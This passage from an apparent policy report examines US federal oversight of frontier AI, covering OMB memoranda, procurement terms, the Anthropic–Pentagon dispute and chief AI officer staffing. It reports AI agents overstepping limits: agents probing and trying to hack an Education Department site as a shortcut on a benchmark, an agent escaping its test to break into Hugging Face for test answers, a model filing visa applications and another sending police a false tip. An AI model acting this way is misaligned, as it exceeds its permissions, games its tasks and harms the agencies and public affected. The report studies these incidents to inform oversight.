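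The channel is meant to build on an accord that AI executives signed at the White House in late September. According to ABC News, Trump had asked them for "tremendous self-policing" after alarming reports of AI systems that evaded their developers' control. He has called the accord "morally binding". By early November, the administration had not explained how it would check whether companies were keeping their promises.

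That task falls to a working group, which Clayton was to run with Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. The White House fired Cairncross in November, according to sources (DiMolfetta, 2026, *White House fires cyber director in wake of outages, sources say*). Trump has chosen Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, to succeed him. Clayton will also run the cyber office while Davies seeks Senate confirmation (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Intelligence chief Jay Clayton to lead White House cyber office*).

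Clayton now directs the intelligence agencies, chairs the task force and leads the White House's work on cybersecurity. If the cyber office keeps its place in the working group, the group's two leaders are the same person. This could make coordination easier for a while, but it leaves little time for each job. Sabin (2026), in *Trump's cyber leadership shake-up comes at a critical moment*, described a leadership vacuum at a time of increasing threats from AI.

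CISA is in a weak position too. According to *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026), the administration left CISA out of public discussion of the task force, and experts warned that the task force could struggle without the agency when dealing with the companies that run critical infrastructure. Trump nominated Michael LoSapio, the security chief of the software company Palantir, to lead CISA, but by November 20 doubts about the nomination were growing.

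These accounts of the task force describe no role for chief AI officers. The one existing connection is that Clayton's Office of the Director of National Intelligence has a seat on the Chief AI Officer Council. Clayton could use the Council to reach the officers at the largest agencies without setting up anything new.

### The case for cooperation

In the first section of Executive Order 14409, the White House attributed the US lead in AI to the country's talented industry and to the government's refusal to impose "overly burdensome regulation". Trump therefore wanted officials to address the new security concerns by working closely with industry, so that the best and most secure technology would be available quickly against any threat.

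This approach has good practical reasons behind it. A model under development exists only on its developer's computers, and the people who understand it best work for that developer. Officials on friendly terms with them may hear about a problem while it is still a suspicion. A company facing a penalty has more reason to consult its lawyers before it reports anything. Cooperation is also fast. The administration finished the tests about two months after signing the order, while the Commerce Department's 2024 proposal to make developers report on their models was still unfinished a year later.

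RANE, a risk intelligence company, warned that restricting the release and export of frontier models could slow American innovation and help Chinese companies sell theirs. The James Madison Institute, a free-market research institute in Florida, was more worried that an administration could demand concessions from companies that cannot earn revenue from a model until the White House approves it. Those concessions might be reasonable at first and later become a way to restrict speech.

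This last objection applies at least as strongly to what the administration actually did. A licensing law would specify what officials could ask for, and a company could sue if they asked for more. An unpublished framework sets fewer limits on officials but gives them similar leverage, because companies remember what happened in June.

Other critics want the government to require more of companies. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research organization, said that companies' voluntary reports had "proven insufficient" and called for mandatory incident reporting, with power to investigate serious cases. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argued that the public should not have to accept high-stakes AI on "institutional faith" without verifiable evidence.

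The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* was more favorable to the order. A mandatory system would need a government test that shows when a model has crossed a dangerous threshold. Trump told officials to build one, which the center considers a sturdier foundation than Biden's 2023 order provided, but he then ruled out using the test for mandatory review.

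Trump could not easily have imposed regulation on his own. A commentary in Just Security argued that a mandatory permit system needs statutory authority, which the order does not invoke, and that courts would quickly block a system without it. The choice between cooperation and regulation therefore belongs to Congress. The Congressional Research Service listed this choice among the questions for lawmakers, along with a proposed bill that would require evaluations of certain models before deployment.

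### What the arrangement leaves uncovered

Cyber risk gets by far the most attention. The NSA, CISA, the Treasury and the Justice Department all have standing instructions to deal with it, and the voluntary tests measure it. This emphasis is understandable, because Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed only days before the administration finished the tests that their AI tools had breached other companies' systems.

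The government has done much less about the other two dangers. Executive Order 14409 gives the government's biologists and weapons scientists no role in examining models. It does not mention the Energy Department, whose laboratories Biden had asked to develop tests for weapons risks. Trump's national security memorandum of the same week, NSPM-11, does direct the secretary of energy and several other officials to work with industry on securing data centers and advanced AI. That could include joint testing, according to the Congressional Research Service, but the purpose is to protect the technology. The country therefore relies on the developers themselves, CAISI's small staff and an unfinished study to address the risk of biological weapons.

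Responsibility for loss of control is even harder to assign. The order's access scheme covers models nearing release, and Arnold also wanted "greater visibility into internal deployments". Michael's reporting channel could provide some of that visibility, but it depends on companies noticing that a model has misbehaved and then telling the government. Companies have obvious reasons to delay reporting an embarrassing incident, and they can't report misbehavior that a model has successfully concealed from them.

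The scheme has gaps even for cyber risk. The Congressional Research Service warned that major developers might decline to take part, that officials might define covered models too narrowly, or that the review might be too short to find a problem. It also pointed out that collecting sensitive details about models in federal systems would create an attractive target for hackers.

Several of these arrangements are also temporary or unsettled. Stand-ins run both CAISI and the national cyber director's office, and the task force's 120 days will end in February. It is unclear who will then follow up on the study or receive the reports that Michael's system is supposed to collect.

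## When frontier models reach agencies' own systems

In 2026, frontier models reached federal agencies' computers in two ways. AI companies' test models reached government websites without permission, and agencies chose to use models with strong hacking abilities. M-25-21 gives chief AI officers duties only when their agency uses the model. Even then, the strictest duties depend on how the model's output affects people's rights or safety, not on what the model could do if it acted by itself.

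### OpenAI's agents on government websites

On September 25, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents, models that can browse the web and act on their own, had used several government websites in unexpected ways. They had collected already public data from the Census Bureau and from two Securities and Exchange Commission sites. OpenAI found no sign that the agents had used the commission's credentials, entered accounts or changed anything, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* (2026). The company found the activity while reviewing its models' past behavior, and it said that most of what it had reviewed so far was routine research.

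The more worrying report that day came from Transluce, a research lab that evaluates AI. Its investigators found that agents, apparently OpenAI's, had tried and failed to break into an Education Department website. *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) dated the attempt to June 17, when agents sent more than 200,000 requests to the department's collection of civil rights data on schools. The investigators found the evidence in a Portuguese web archive.

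The agents were probably trying to answer a question from a public test of web research, and nobody seems to have asked them to hack anything. Their requests match a question about which of four southern states had the most school counselors relative to the number of students reported as victims of race-related harassment or bullying. More than 10,000 of the requests carried a tag beginning with "oai", which suggests a link to OpenAI but doesn't prove one. OpenAI said it was reviewing the findings.

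The attempt was crude, and Cable and colleagues found no case of agents obtaining nonpublic information. They also found agents aggressively probing other sites, including those of the White House and the Defense, Justice and Commerce departments, but could not attribute all of this activity to OpenAI. The Education Department incident still matters for frontier risk because the agents apparently tried hacking as a shortcut on a harmless assignment, and a more capable model might have succeeded.

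Transluce told the department on September 25, 100 days after the attempt. A department spokesperson said its reviews had found "no evidence of any impact to our website or databases". This is reassuring about damage, but it leaves open whether anyone there had noticed the requests in June. The spokesperson is the only department official in ABC News' account, which mentions no chief AI officer.

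### An Anthropic model applies for visas

On October 8, Anthropic told the State Department that one of its test models had been applying for visas. It submitted one application in May and 19 in August, all for temporary visits, through the form on the department's public website. A department official said the department had not processed any of the applications and nobody had hacked its systems, according to *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026).

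Anthropic discovered the applications in late September. It found them by reviewing transcripts of its tests, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026). The first application had gone unnoticed for about four months, and the department learned of it only because Anthropic disclosed it.

In a separate test, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide. The model was inventing and carrying out tasks on randomly chosen webpages when it came across the department's tip form. Anthropic had told it not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data or buy anything, but had not ruled out submitting forms, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). The tip, dated July 18, ended up as spam and never reached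 investigators. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Haiku is one of Anthropic's smaller models, so such an incident does not require a frontier model.

The leaders of the White House's Super Intelligence Force handled the federal response. They told Anthropic to inform the public and everyone affected, and to help repair any harm. They also said that reporting such incidents was "not optional" for any AI company. Anthropic turned off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably caught such behavior.

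The State Department had an acting chief AI officer that month, but Curi and colleagues do not mention one. M-25-21 gave the officer no reason to be involved, because the department was not using the model that submitted the visa applications. If the department had used AI to assess the risk these applicants posed, the officer would have had to treat that system as high-impact unless an official documented otherwise.

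### When the agency is a target

In both incidents, the agencies were targets, so cybersecurity officials were responsible for protecting agency systems. Under the Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014, agency heads must protect their information and systems from unauthorized access and use. They do so mainly through the chief information officer and a senior information security officer. CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency, helps agencies respond to incidents.

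This division of responsibility makes sense because the Education Department's website has to withstand attacks whether they come from an AI model or a person. During an attack, the security staff need to block the requests and check for damage, and an official who specializes in the department's own AI would have little to add.

The chief AI officer has more reason to be interested afterward, because an attack by a test model is evidence of how that model, or a closely related one, behaves. If the department also buys AI from the same developer, it may want to reconsider how much access that AI has to its files. M-25-21 does not require the officer to look into this for a routine use. The officer might not know about the attack, since the developer or an outside researcher may report it to the security staff, the press office or the White House.

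### Claude Mythos Preview

In the spring of 2026, some government bodies sought out a dangerous model. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* (2026) reported that Anthropic had held back Claude Mythos Preview from public release because the model could quickly find and exploit critical security flaws. The same ability also made the model useful for defense. According to Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product* (2026), most of the companies with early access to Mythos or OpenAI's comparable model were searching their own systems for flaws. Many agencies had good reason to do the same, because they depend on old systems that are hard to secure.

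Trump had banned agencies from working with Anthropic, and the Defense Department had labeled the company a "supply chain risk" after a dispute with it over safeguards. By mid-April, agencies were quietly getting around the ban, and CAISI was testing how well Mythos could hack, according to a Politico story summarized in Reuters' *Federal agencies skirt Trump's Anthropic ban to test its advanced AI model* (2026). Reuters could not immediately confirm the story, but Axios separately reported that the NSA, which is part of the Defense Department, was testing the model too.

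The tests suggest why officials were so interested. Associated Press' *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* cites an unnamed official who said that Mythos found vulnerabilities in highly sensitive government systems during an exercise run by Anthropic and the intelligence agencies. The government was much better off learning about these flaws from its own exercise than from an attacker. The exercise also showed that the model could be dangerous inside a government network if it did more than its operators asked.

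M-25-21 probably had little bearing on these tests because it excludes general testing methods and national security systems. The memorandum would matter more if a civilian department used Mythos to search its own ordinary network for flaws.

A decision to let civilian departments do this would concern both of the jobs Gregory Barbaccia held that spring, federal chief information officer and federal chief AI officer. He was responsible for both network security and AI governance, which many departments split between two people.

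#### What the department would have to check

Suppose a civilian department gets access to Mythos and uses it to search for flaws in its network. The chief AI officer adds the use to the inventory, and the department has to decide whether the use is high-impact. It might qualify because the model's findings could be a principal basis for deciding what to repair first, and a bad decision could expose sensitive information or interrupt a critical service. But an official could argue that the findings merely inform engineers, who check each flaw themselves before acting.

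If the department decides that the use is high-impact, the minimum practices will help, but much depends on how it does the required testing. It could test only whether the model finds real flaws without too many false alarms, and still say that it had tested the model for its intended purpose. A careful department would also test whether the model stays within the part of the network it is supposed to search.

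If the department decides that the use is not high-impact, none of these practices applies, even though the model can break into computers. The department could therefore put the model in the same category as a program that summarizes meetings.

Bob Costello, CISA's former chief information officer, thinks a federal incident could start with an agency using advanced AI to test its own defenses, if the test "goes sideways" and the AI moves into a neighboring system (Nextgov/FCW, *Federal systems increasingly likely to face accidental AI breach after Hugging Face*, 2026).

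### GPT-5.6 at the Department of Health and Human Services

Something similar had already happened at a private company. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit software flaws when an agent escaped the test environment. The agent broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, and spent days searching its systems for answers to the test. OpenAI had not told it to attack anyone. The agent ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype.

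Late that month, the Department of Health and Human Services gave all its staff access to several GPT-5.6 models, including Sol, according to Nextgov/FCW's *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use* (2026). OpenAI offered the models to agencies through ChatGPT Enterprise, which the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) had already authorized. FedRAMP checks the security of cloud services for the government. Federal customers got access to the new models one day after the public did.

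FedRAMP authorizes the service as a whole, so OpenAI could add the GPT-5.6 models to ChatGPT Enterprise in July under the authorization it had received in April. That authorization allows the service to handle sensitive but unclassified information. This approach is practical because agencies would fall far behind if they had to wait for a full security review of every new model, but the April authorization cannot reflect anything learned about the models in July.

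FedRAMP's director, Pete Waterman, was clearly troubled by the attack. At a conference on July 23, he told companies that were careless about security, "I don't want you in the federal marketplace," but the GPT-5.6 models were available to agencies.

The department's decision was less reckless than it may seem, because OpenAI had deliberately reduced some safeguards for the test in which the agent escaped, and the research prototype may have caused much of the damage. A chat assistant that cannot reach other systems also has few ways to cause harm. The danger increases as agencies connect models to their data and let them act. The General Services Administration was preparing a hackathon in August for public employees to build such connections, though only in isolated test environments and without restricted data.

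Nextgov/FCW's account does not mention the department's chief AI officer. If staff use Sol only for drafting and research, the officer has the same duties under M-25-21 as for a much weaker model. The attack on Hugging Face does not change those duties, because it was unrelated to the department's use of the model.

### Do cybersecurity rules already fill the gap?

One could reply that chief AI officers can leave this to cybersecurity officials, who already deal with it. Most of the former officials and security experts who spoke to Nextgov/FCW in August disagreed that AI agents had made the government's existing methods obsolete. Leslie Nielsen, the security chief at Mimecast, called an agent "just a fast hacker". The agent that attacked Hugging Face exploited familiar weaknesses, such as exposed systems and stolen credentials.

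Good security also does not require understanding the model. Duncan Greatwood, who runs the security company Xage, recommended "bounded autonomy", in which separate controls prevent an agent from reaching systems or changing data without authorization. He thought agencies should not rely on instructions alone, because an agent may get around them. The false homicide tip supports his view, since Anthropic gave its model a sensible list of prohibitions but omitted the relevant one.

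This reply is fairly convincing when the agency is a target, but its main weakness there is practical. AI can continuously try many routes into a network, and some civilian agencies lack the staff and defenses to keep up, according to Michael Leland of Island, which makes a secure web browser. Ellen Boehm of Keyfactor, another security company, put the chance of a comparable federal incident at "seven out of 10", though her estimate means little without a time limit. These experts may be right, but several of them work for companies that sell conventional security products, so they have an interest in believing both that the danger is serious and that conventional security is the answer.

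The visa applications are a different problem. The model used a public form for its intended purpose, and the State Department said that its systems were never compromised. A firewall cannot detect insincere applications, so the department has to rely on its usual fraud checks. It could struggle to carry them out if models submitted 20,000 applications instead of 20.

Cybersecurity rules also cover less when the agency itself uses the model. Access controls are good at keeping out anyone without permission, but an agency gives its own model permission. Security staff know this problem from employees who abuse their access. They can limit what the model can reach, record what it does and cut it off. To set sensible limits, though, someone first has to judge how much access a model with these abilities should have.

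That judgment requires knowledge from two offices. The security staff know which systems hold sensitive data and how they are connected. The chief AI officer knows, at least in principle, which models the agency uses and for what. M-25-21 brings both kinds of official together on the AI governance boards of the largest agencies, but it does not require a board to approve a model's access to the network. An agency could require that approval without a new law. Otherwise, the security staff may review a cloud service and the chief AI officer may review a use, while neither examines what the model in that service could do.

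Even excellent cybersecurity would address only some of the dangers of frontier models. OpenAI designed GPT-5.6 Sol for biological work as well as programming, and the Department of Health and Human Services employs thousands of biologists. The model would not need to break into anything or exceed its permissions to give one of them instructions for making a virus more dangerous. The department would depend on OpenAI's safeguards to make the model refuse.

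## Using government purchasing to set safety terms

OMB's memoranda do not bind AI developers, but contracts with agencies do, so rules about agencies' own AI already reach frontier developers through purchasing. The Trump administration has used contracts to influence the politics of chatbots' answers and to fight one developer's limits on military use. Agencies could also use contracts to ask for precautions against frontier risk, but the government is too small a customer to get expensive ones this way.

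### How a contract term works

An agency that wants to buy AI usually issues a solicitation describing what it needs and the conditions a seller must accept. Companies that dislike the conditions do not have to bid, but the winner promises to meet them, and the agency may be able to withhold payment or end the contract if the company breaks that promise. Unlike a regulation, which would bind every developer, these conditions bind only developers that choose to sell to the agency.

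The general rules for buying AI are in M-25-22, Vought's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), which OMB issued on the same day as M-25-21. They apply to contracts from solicitations issued on or after September 30, 2025, and to older contracts that agencies renew or extend after that date. Besides covering privacy and intellectual property, the contracts must:

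- forbid the vendor to train commercial AI on the agency's nonpublic data without its explicit consent
- make it affordable for the agency to switch to another vendor
- ensure that high-impact uses comply with the minimum practices in M-25-21
- let the agency regularly evaluate the AI's "performance, risks, and effectiveness", with enough access and time to do so independently

Vought also encourages agencies to make vendors meet performance standards before deploying a new version. Agencies should consider asking for notice before a vendor adds new AI features.

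Most of these terms protect the agency as a customer. The required testing, which uses data the vendor has not seen, is meant to show that the AI is "fit for purpose". An agency could use the same access to find out whether a model would help someone break into a bank, but M-25-22 does not direct it to.

M-25-22 has most of the same exclusions as M-25-21, including national security systems. It also excludes the intelligence agencies and common commercial products with some AI inside, such as a word processor that corrects grammar. One of its footnotes describes high-impact AI as "the primary basis" for a decision, so officials who have been applying too narrow a test could have taken it from OMB's purchasing rules.

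### "Unbiased" language models

In July 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. OMB implemented it on December 11 through memo M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025). New contracts for large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, must include two principles. The first, "truth-seeking", requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. The second, "ideological neutrality", bars developers from intentionally building partisan judgments into a model's answers, unless the user asks for those judgments or can readily see them.

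Whatever the merits of these principles, M-26-04 is an important precedent because it applies to any language model an agency buys, "regardless of the manner in which" the agency deploys it. A model that only drafts email must meet the same minimum terms as one that decides benefits claims. Although OMB had argued in 2024 that risk depends heavily on context, this rule covers the model itself.

Agencies must ask each vendor for its acceptable use policy, which explains what customers may and may not do with the model. They must also ask for a model card or similar document, which often summarizes the model's training, known risks, safeguards and test scores. They can request more, such as bias test results, but should avoid demanding sensitive technical data where practical.

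Vought told agencies to identify these requirements as "material to eligibility and payment". If a vendor refuses to correct a violation, the agency then has grounds to terminate the contract for default. The law firm Crowell & Moring's client note *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* (2025) advised vendors to review the new clauses carefully because of the risk of termination and legal exposure.

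OMB took less than five months to turn the president's order into contract requirements. But those requirements may not last much longer than the contracts, because M-26-04 expires on December 11, 2027, unless OMB extends it.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Developers can also use contracts to set conditions for the government. Anthropic's terms prohibited the Defense Department from using its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare. The department accepted these terms for some time. In July 2025 it awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

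That fall, the department asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. It thought Claude was too unreliable for autonomous warfare and that existing law did not account for the surveillance that AI makes possible. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that all of the department's AI contracts include an "any lawful use" term, and on February 24 he gave Anthropic three days to agree.

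Anthropic refused. On February 27, Trump told every agency to stop using the company's products. Hegseth said he was designating Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label Congress created to protect military systems from sabotage by adversaries, and told military contractors to stop all business with the company. The General Services Administration and the Office of Personnel Management cut off access to Claude the same day.

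Anthropic sued in two courts, because the department had relied on two different statutes, and the results so far conflict:

| Court | Decision | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Federal district court in northern California | On August 27, 2026, Judge Rita Lin struck down the designation under one statute and found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism | The government's appeal against her earlier, temporary order was on hold in August, pending the other case |
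| Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. | On September 25, 2026, two of three judges upheld the designation under the other statute | On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case |

The request for a rehearing was still pending in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought the full court would probably grant the request, because the court had reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. Meanwhile, the Pentagon has been replacing Claude, and in September it was about to finish moving its classified AI work to other suppliers (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

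Lin objected to how the department had punished a company that said no, not to its right to choose its suppliers. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, a statement from the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) accepts that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a vital supplier reserves control over lawful military uses.

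This would be a serious concern if Anthropic could switch Claude off during a battle. But Lin found it undisputed that the company could not see the department's prompts or alter a model it had delivered. Anthropic's two restrictions were only promises by the department, and the company had no technical means of enforcing them. A developer's safety promise to an agency would be just as fragile if the agency could not check it.

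The dispute also shows that purchasing can weaken safeguards as well as strengthen them. Hegseth told Anthropic that other vendors had never raised such concerns. A government that wanted stricter safeguards could likewise use competition between developers by buying from whichever accepted its terms.

### The proposal on Chinese models

On November 20, 2026, the Republican chairs of two House committees recommended barring Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*. In their report, they named Airbnb and DoorDash among the American companies using such models and warned that removing the models later would take years.

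M-25-22 already makes it federal policy to buy American AI where the law allows. The chairs' proposal could go further, depending on how officials wrote it. M-25-22 and M-26-04 exclude AI that a contractor uses only incidentally in government work, but a ban on using certain models in "federal contract work" might cover that use.

The proposal also suggests a way to set terms for open-weight models. When someone downloads a model for free, the developer may never sign a contract, so an agency can't impose terms on the developer. M-26-04 therefore exempts models under free, open-source licenses and only advises agencies to check them before use. The chairs would put the obligation on the contractor, who does sign a contract.

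### Terms for frontier risk

Agencies could add terms on frontier risk to the contracts they already write. Three candidates have rough equivalents in the current rules.

| Possible term | Closest existing rule | What the term would add |
|---|---|---|
| Published safety framework | M-26-04 has agencies request a model card, which often covers risks and safeguards | A commitment on what the developer will do if one of its models becomes dangerous |
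| Outside testing | M-25-22 gives agencies access and time to evaluate the AI | Tests for help with weapons, for hacking and for evading control, by qualified testers |
| Incident notice | M-25-22 suggests asking for notice of new features | Prompt reports of break-ins, escapes from tests and similar events, even if they happen elsewhere |

Some agencies could start without new rules. A footnote in M-26-04 lets them use vendors' disclosures "more broadly in the evaluation of offers" if the solicitation includes relevant criteria. A department could therefore state in its solicitation that it will compare developers' safeguards against misuse and give extra credit for the best safeguards when it chooses a supplier.

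Outside testing would probably add the most. CAISI now tests models only when developers agree, but a contract could make that agreement a condition of sale. Most agencies could then rely on CAISI's results instead of hiring their own weapons experts. CAISI would need more money if many agencies did this, and it would have to share its findings with them.

A contract term requiring the developer to report incidents within, say, three days of discovery would have helped the State Department only a little in the case of the visa applications. It could have saved a week or two, but most of the delay came before the developer noticed the incident. A useful term would also require the developer to monitor its test models.

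The statutes behind OMB's purchasing rules concern agencies' own AI, so OMB has a stronger legal basis for setting conditions on the products agencies buy than on everything a developer does. A president could strengthen OMB's position with an executive order, as Trump did for M-26-04. Testing whether a model stays within its permissions seems at least as relevant to a purchase as testing whether it is politically neutral.

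### What the government's business is worth

A developer will accept a term if the sale is worth more than the term costs. The money federal agencies have legally committed to spend on AI rose from $355 million in 2024 to $7.2 billion in 2026, according to *From governance to execution in federal AI policy*, a Brookings analysis (Denford, Dawson and Desouza, 2026).

Federal obligations of $7.2 billion are still a small part of the market, about 0.3% of the $2.5 trillion forecast for worldwide AI spending in 2026 that Denford and colleagues cite. Much of the worldwide total pays for infrastructure, so software may be a fairer comparison. Software accounts for about 18% of the forecast, or $450 billion, and federal obligations would equal 1.6% of that amount. Even the 1.6% figure probably overstates the government's importance to developers, because many federal AI contracts are for professional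 and technical services.

The money is also concentrated in one department. Denford and colleagues attribute $90 billion to the Defense Department. This must be the most its contracts could eventually pay, since it far exceeds what all agencies have obligated. The equivalent total for the whole government is $91.8 billion, which leaves less than $2 billion for all other agencies. Commerce has $197 million and Health and Human Services $138 million. Civilian agencies therefore have the least money to bargain with, even though the OMB memoranda apply mostly to their systems.

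The Anthropic case gives a rough idea of how much revenue a single developer can have at stake. Anthropic's agreement with the Pentagon was worth up to $100 million a year. The company told the court that losing its business with all federal agencies and defense contractors could reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". That implies it expected total revenue of more than $2 billion, so the Pentagon agreement would have provided less than 5% of it, and probably much less.

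Suppose a developer earns $20 billion a year, of which $100 million, or 0.5%, comes from the government. If a safety term delayed the developer's releases enough to cost it 1% of its other sales, it would lose $199 million to keep $100 million, and would do better to give up the contract. If the term only required it to publish a framework and report incidents, at a cost of perhaps $5 million a year, it would probably agree. On these figures, purchasing can secure disclosure and some testing, but it cannot make a developer hold back a profitable model.

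#### Contractors and other customers

The government has more influence over AI developers than its own spending suggests, because its contractors buy AI too. The "multiple billions" Anthropic feared losing included its business with defense contractors and were at least 20 times the yearly value of its Pentagon agreement. Developers would have a much stronger reason to accept safety terms if contractors could use only models that met them.

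The California ruling limits how far the government can use purchasing to set safety terms. Lin found that Hegseth had no authority to make contractors drop Anthropic in work unrelated to the military. A term that covered only the AI a contractor uses on a federal project would be easier to defend, though it would put less money at stake.

The government's choices as a customer also influence other buyers. A bank that cannot test a model may be reassured that a federal department has done so. The best evidence for this effect comes from a ban. After the February announcements, more than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with what the company called "deep fear, confusion, and doubt". Some were probably worried about their own federal contracts, so their reaction does not prove that they valued the government's opinion of Claude. Federal approval would presumably attract customers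 more slowly than a public ban drives them away, but it could still make a modest safety term worth accepting for a company.

### What contract terms would miss

Some developers would refuse anyway. Anthropic risked billions of dollars to keep two restrictions, and a company with fewer government customers would lose much less by refusing. Refusal would also hurt the government. Officials wanted Anthropic's Mythos model even while the government defended its ban on the company in court. An agency that badly needs a particular model cannot easily insist on terms its developer dislikes.

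Once an agency depends on a model, its threat to cancel the contract becomes less convincing. Trump gave the Pentagon six months to phase out Claude, and the department was still moving its classified work off the model in September. An agency might more credibly threaten a smaller penalty, such as withholding part of a payment.

A safety term in a purchasing contract may also bind only the version of a model that the agency buys. National security agencies use Claude Gov, which has different safeguards from the commercial model. A developer could meet the government's terms in a special version and leave the version it sells to everyone else unchanged. Anthropic also replaces its models instead of updating them, so test results for one model are weak evidence about the next. Agencies would have to write terms that cover successor models and require new tests for each one.

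Some terms depend less on which version an agency buys. A safety framework normally describes how a company handles all its models, and an incident report can cover any of them. When agencies buy the ordinary commercial product, as Health and Human Services did with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models, testing it also helps the public. It would be wasteful for a developer to fix a dangerous flaw for only one customer.

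Purchasing has the least influence over models that nobody offers to the government. These include research prototypes, such as the one involved in the attack on Hugging Face, and models a developer uses only internally. A contract could require a company to report incidents with such models, but an agency would struggle to justify testing a product it was not buying. To reach every developer, the government would need a law or something like the export controls it used in June.

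### Who signs the contract

Contracting officers, not chief AI officers, sign these contracts and have the legal authority to commit the government to a purchase. When the Energy Department told its staff how to apply M-26-04, it gave its contracting officers the final say on what the instructions meant for contracts (Department of Energy's *Acquisition Letter No. AL-2026-05*, 2026).

M-25-22 gives chief AI officers hardly any role. It mentions them only through their Council, which periodically reviews how agencies handle data and intellectual property in AI purchases. Each purchase needs a team of relevant officials. The suggested members include experts in cybersecurity, privacy, law and "other areas as necessary", and a chief AI officer could join under that last category.

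Agencies often buy AI through resellers or as part of a larger product, so the contracting officer may not be dealing with the developer. Vought acknowledges in M-26-04 that what an agency can learn then depends on whether the developer will cooperate through the middleman. A reseller could promise to pass on incident reports only if the developer had first promised to supply them.

OMB can solve part of this problem by writing standard terms, so that a contracting officer at a small agency does not have to negotiate alone with OpenAI or Google. The officer can then confirm that a vendor has submitted a safety framework and test results, but deciding whether they are good enough would still take someone who understands frontier models.

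## Whether the officers could carry more

A chief AI officer seems the natural person to judge a developer's safety framework or test results before an agency buys a model. But at many agencies the officer is temporary, has another senior job or is hard to identify. The officers' instructions to promote AI could also make it awkward for them to warn against a particular model.

### Who holds the post

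GovCIO Media last updated its roster on October 19, 2026. It covers 25 agencies besides the White House.

| Position in the roster | Agencies |
|---|---|
| Officer unknown (6) | CISA, Energy, Homeland Security, Housing and Urban Development, Justice, Social Security |
| No officer, but two other officials oversee AI (1) | National Archives |
| Acting officer with another post (3) | Health and Human Services, NASA, State |
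| Acting officer with no other clear post (4) | National Science Foundation, Office of Personnel Management, Transportation, Veterans Affairs |
| Regular officer with another post (6) | Agriculture, Commerce, Education, Environmental Protection Agency, Federal Trade Commission, Labor |
| Regular officer with no other clear post (5) | Defense, Food and Drug Administration, General Services Administration, Interior, Treasury |

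Of the 18 people the outlet named, seven were acting and nine clearly had a second post. The last row includes some doubtful cases. The Pentagon's officer was responsible for all digital matters as well as AI, and the Food and Drug Administration's was a deputy commissioner for technology. Interior's compliance plan names Jay McMaster, but his LinkedIn profile says that he became an "AI Systems Architect" in February. The clearest cases of a regular officer with no other job are Paras Malik at the Treasury and Zach Whitman at the General Services Administration (GSA).

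The six unknowns slightly overstate the problem. CISA is part of Homeland Security, which has to name an officer only for the department as a whole. At Energy, the outlet found a deputy chief AI officer but no chief. Housing's previous chief information officer was also its chief AI officer. Two days after the roster came out, FedScoop's *HUD officially elevates former EV engineer David Julian to CIO* (2026) reported Julian's promotion to chief information officer, so he may have inherited both titles.

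Reporters compiled the unofficial roster from agency websites, compliance plans and LinkedIn profiles, which sometimes disagree. The Office of Personnel Management's 2025 plan names Perryn Ashmore as acting officer, while his LinkedIn page lists him as assistant director of enterprise learning. The National Science Foundation's website does not list its reported acting officer.

OMB should have a better list, because agencies must report every change of officer to it. But the Chief AI Officers Council's public page, *Leadership & Members*, names the member agencies and not their officers. *From Policy to Practice* (Petrosyan and Akinwumi, 2024) compared officers' profiles with the requirements of the post and put transparency about the officers first among its recommendations. Two years later, greater transparency would still be an easy improvement.

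The Council's list helps show how much the gaps matter, because they affect more than half of its 21 member agencies. GovCIO Media's roster covers 20 of those agencies. The outlet could not identify an officer at four of them, and seven had an acting one. The roster omits the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, where the chief information officer, Scott Flanders, oversees AI, according to GovCIO Media's *Federal CIO Tracker*.

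Whitman and Agriculture's Christopher Alvares have both served since 2023. But Lisa Einstein left CISA after about six months as its first chief AI officer, Antoine McCord left Homeland Security after about 17 months, and Amy Ritualo has been State's acting chief AI officer since January 2025. An acting officer may be competent but is in a weak position to challenge the department's leaders over a product they like.

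In September, Health and Human Services, Transportation and Veterans Affairs each had an acting chief AI officer and an acting chief information officer, the officials best placed to judge a model's access to the network. David Hong held both posts at Health and Human Services.

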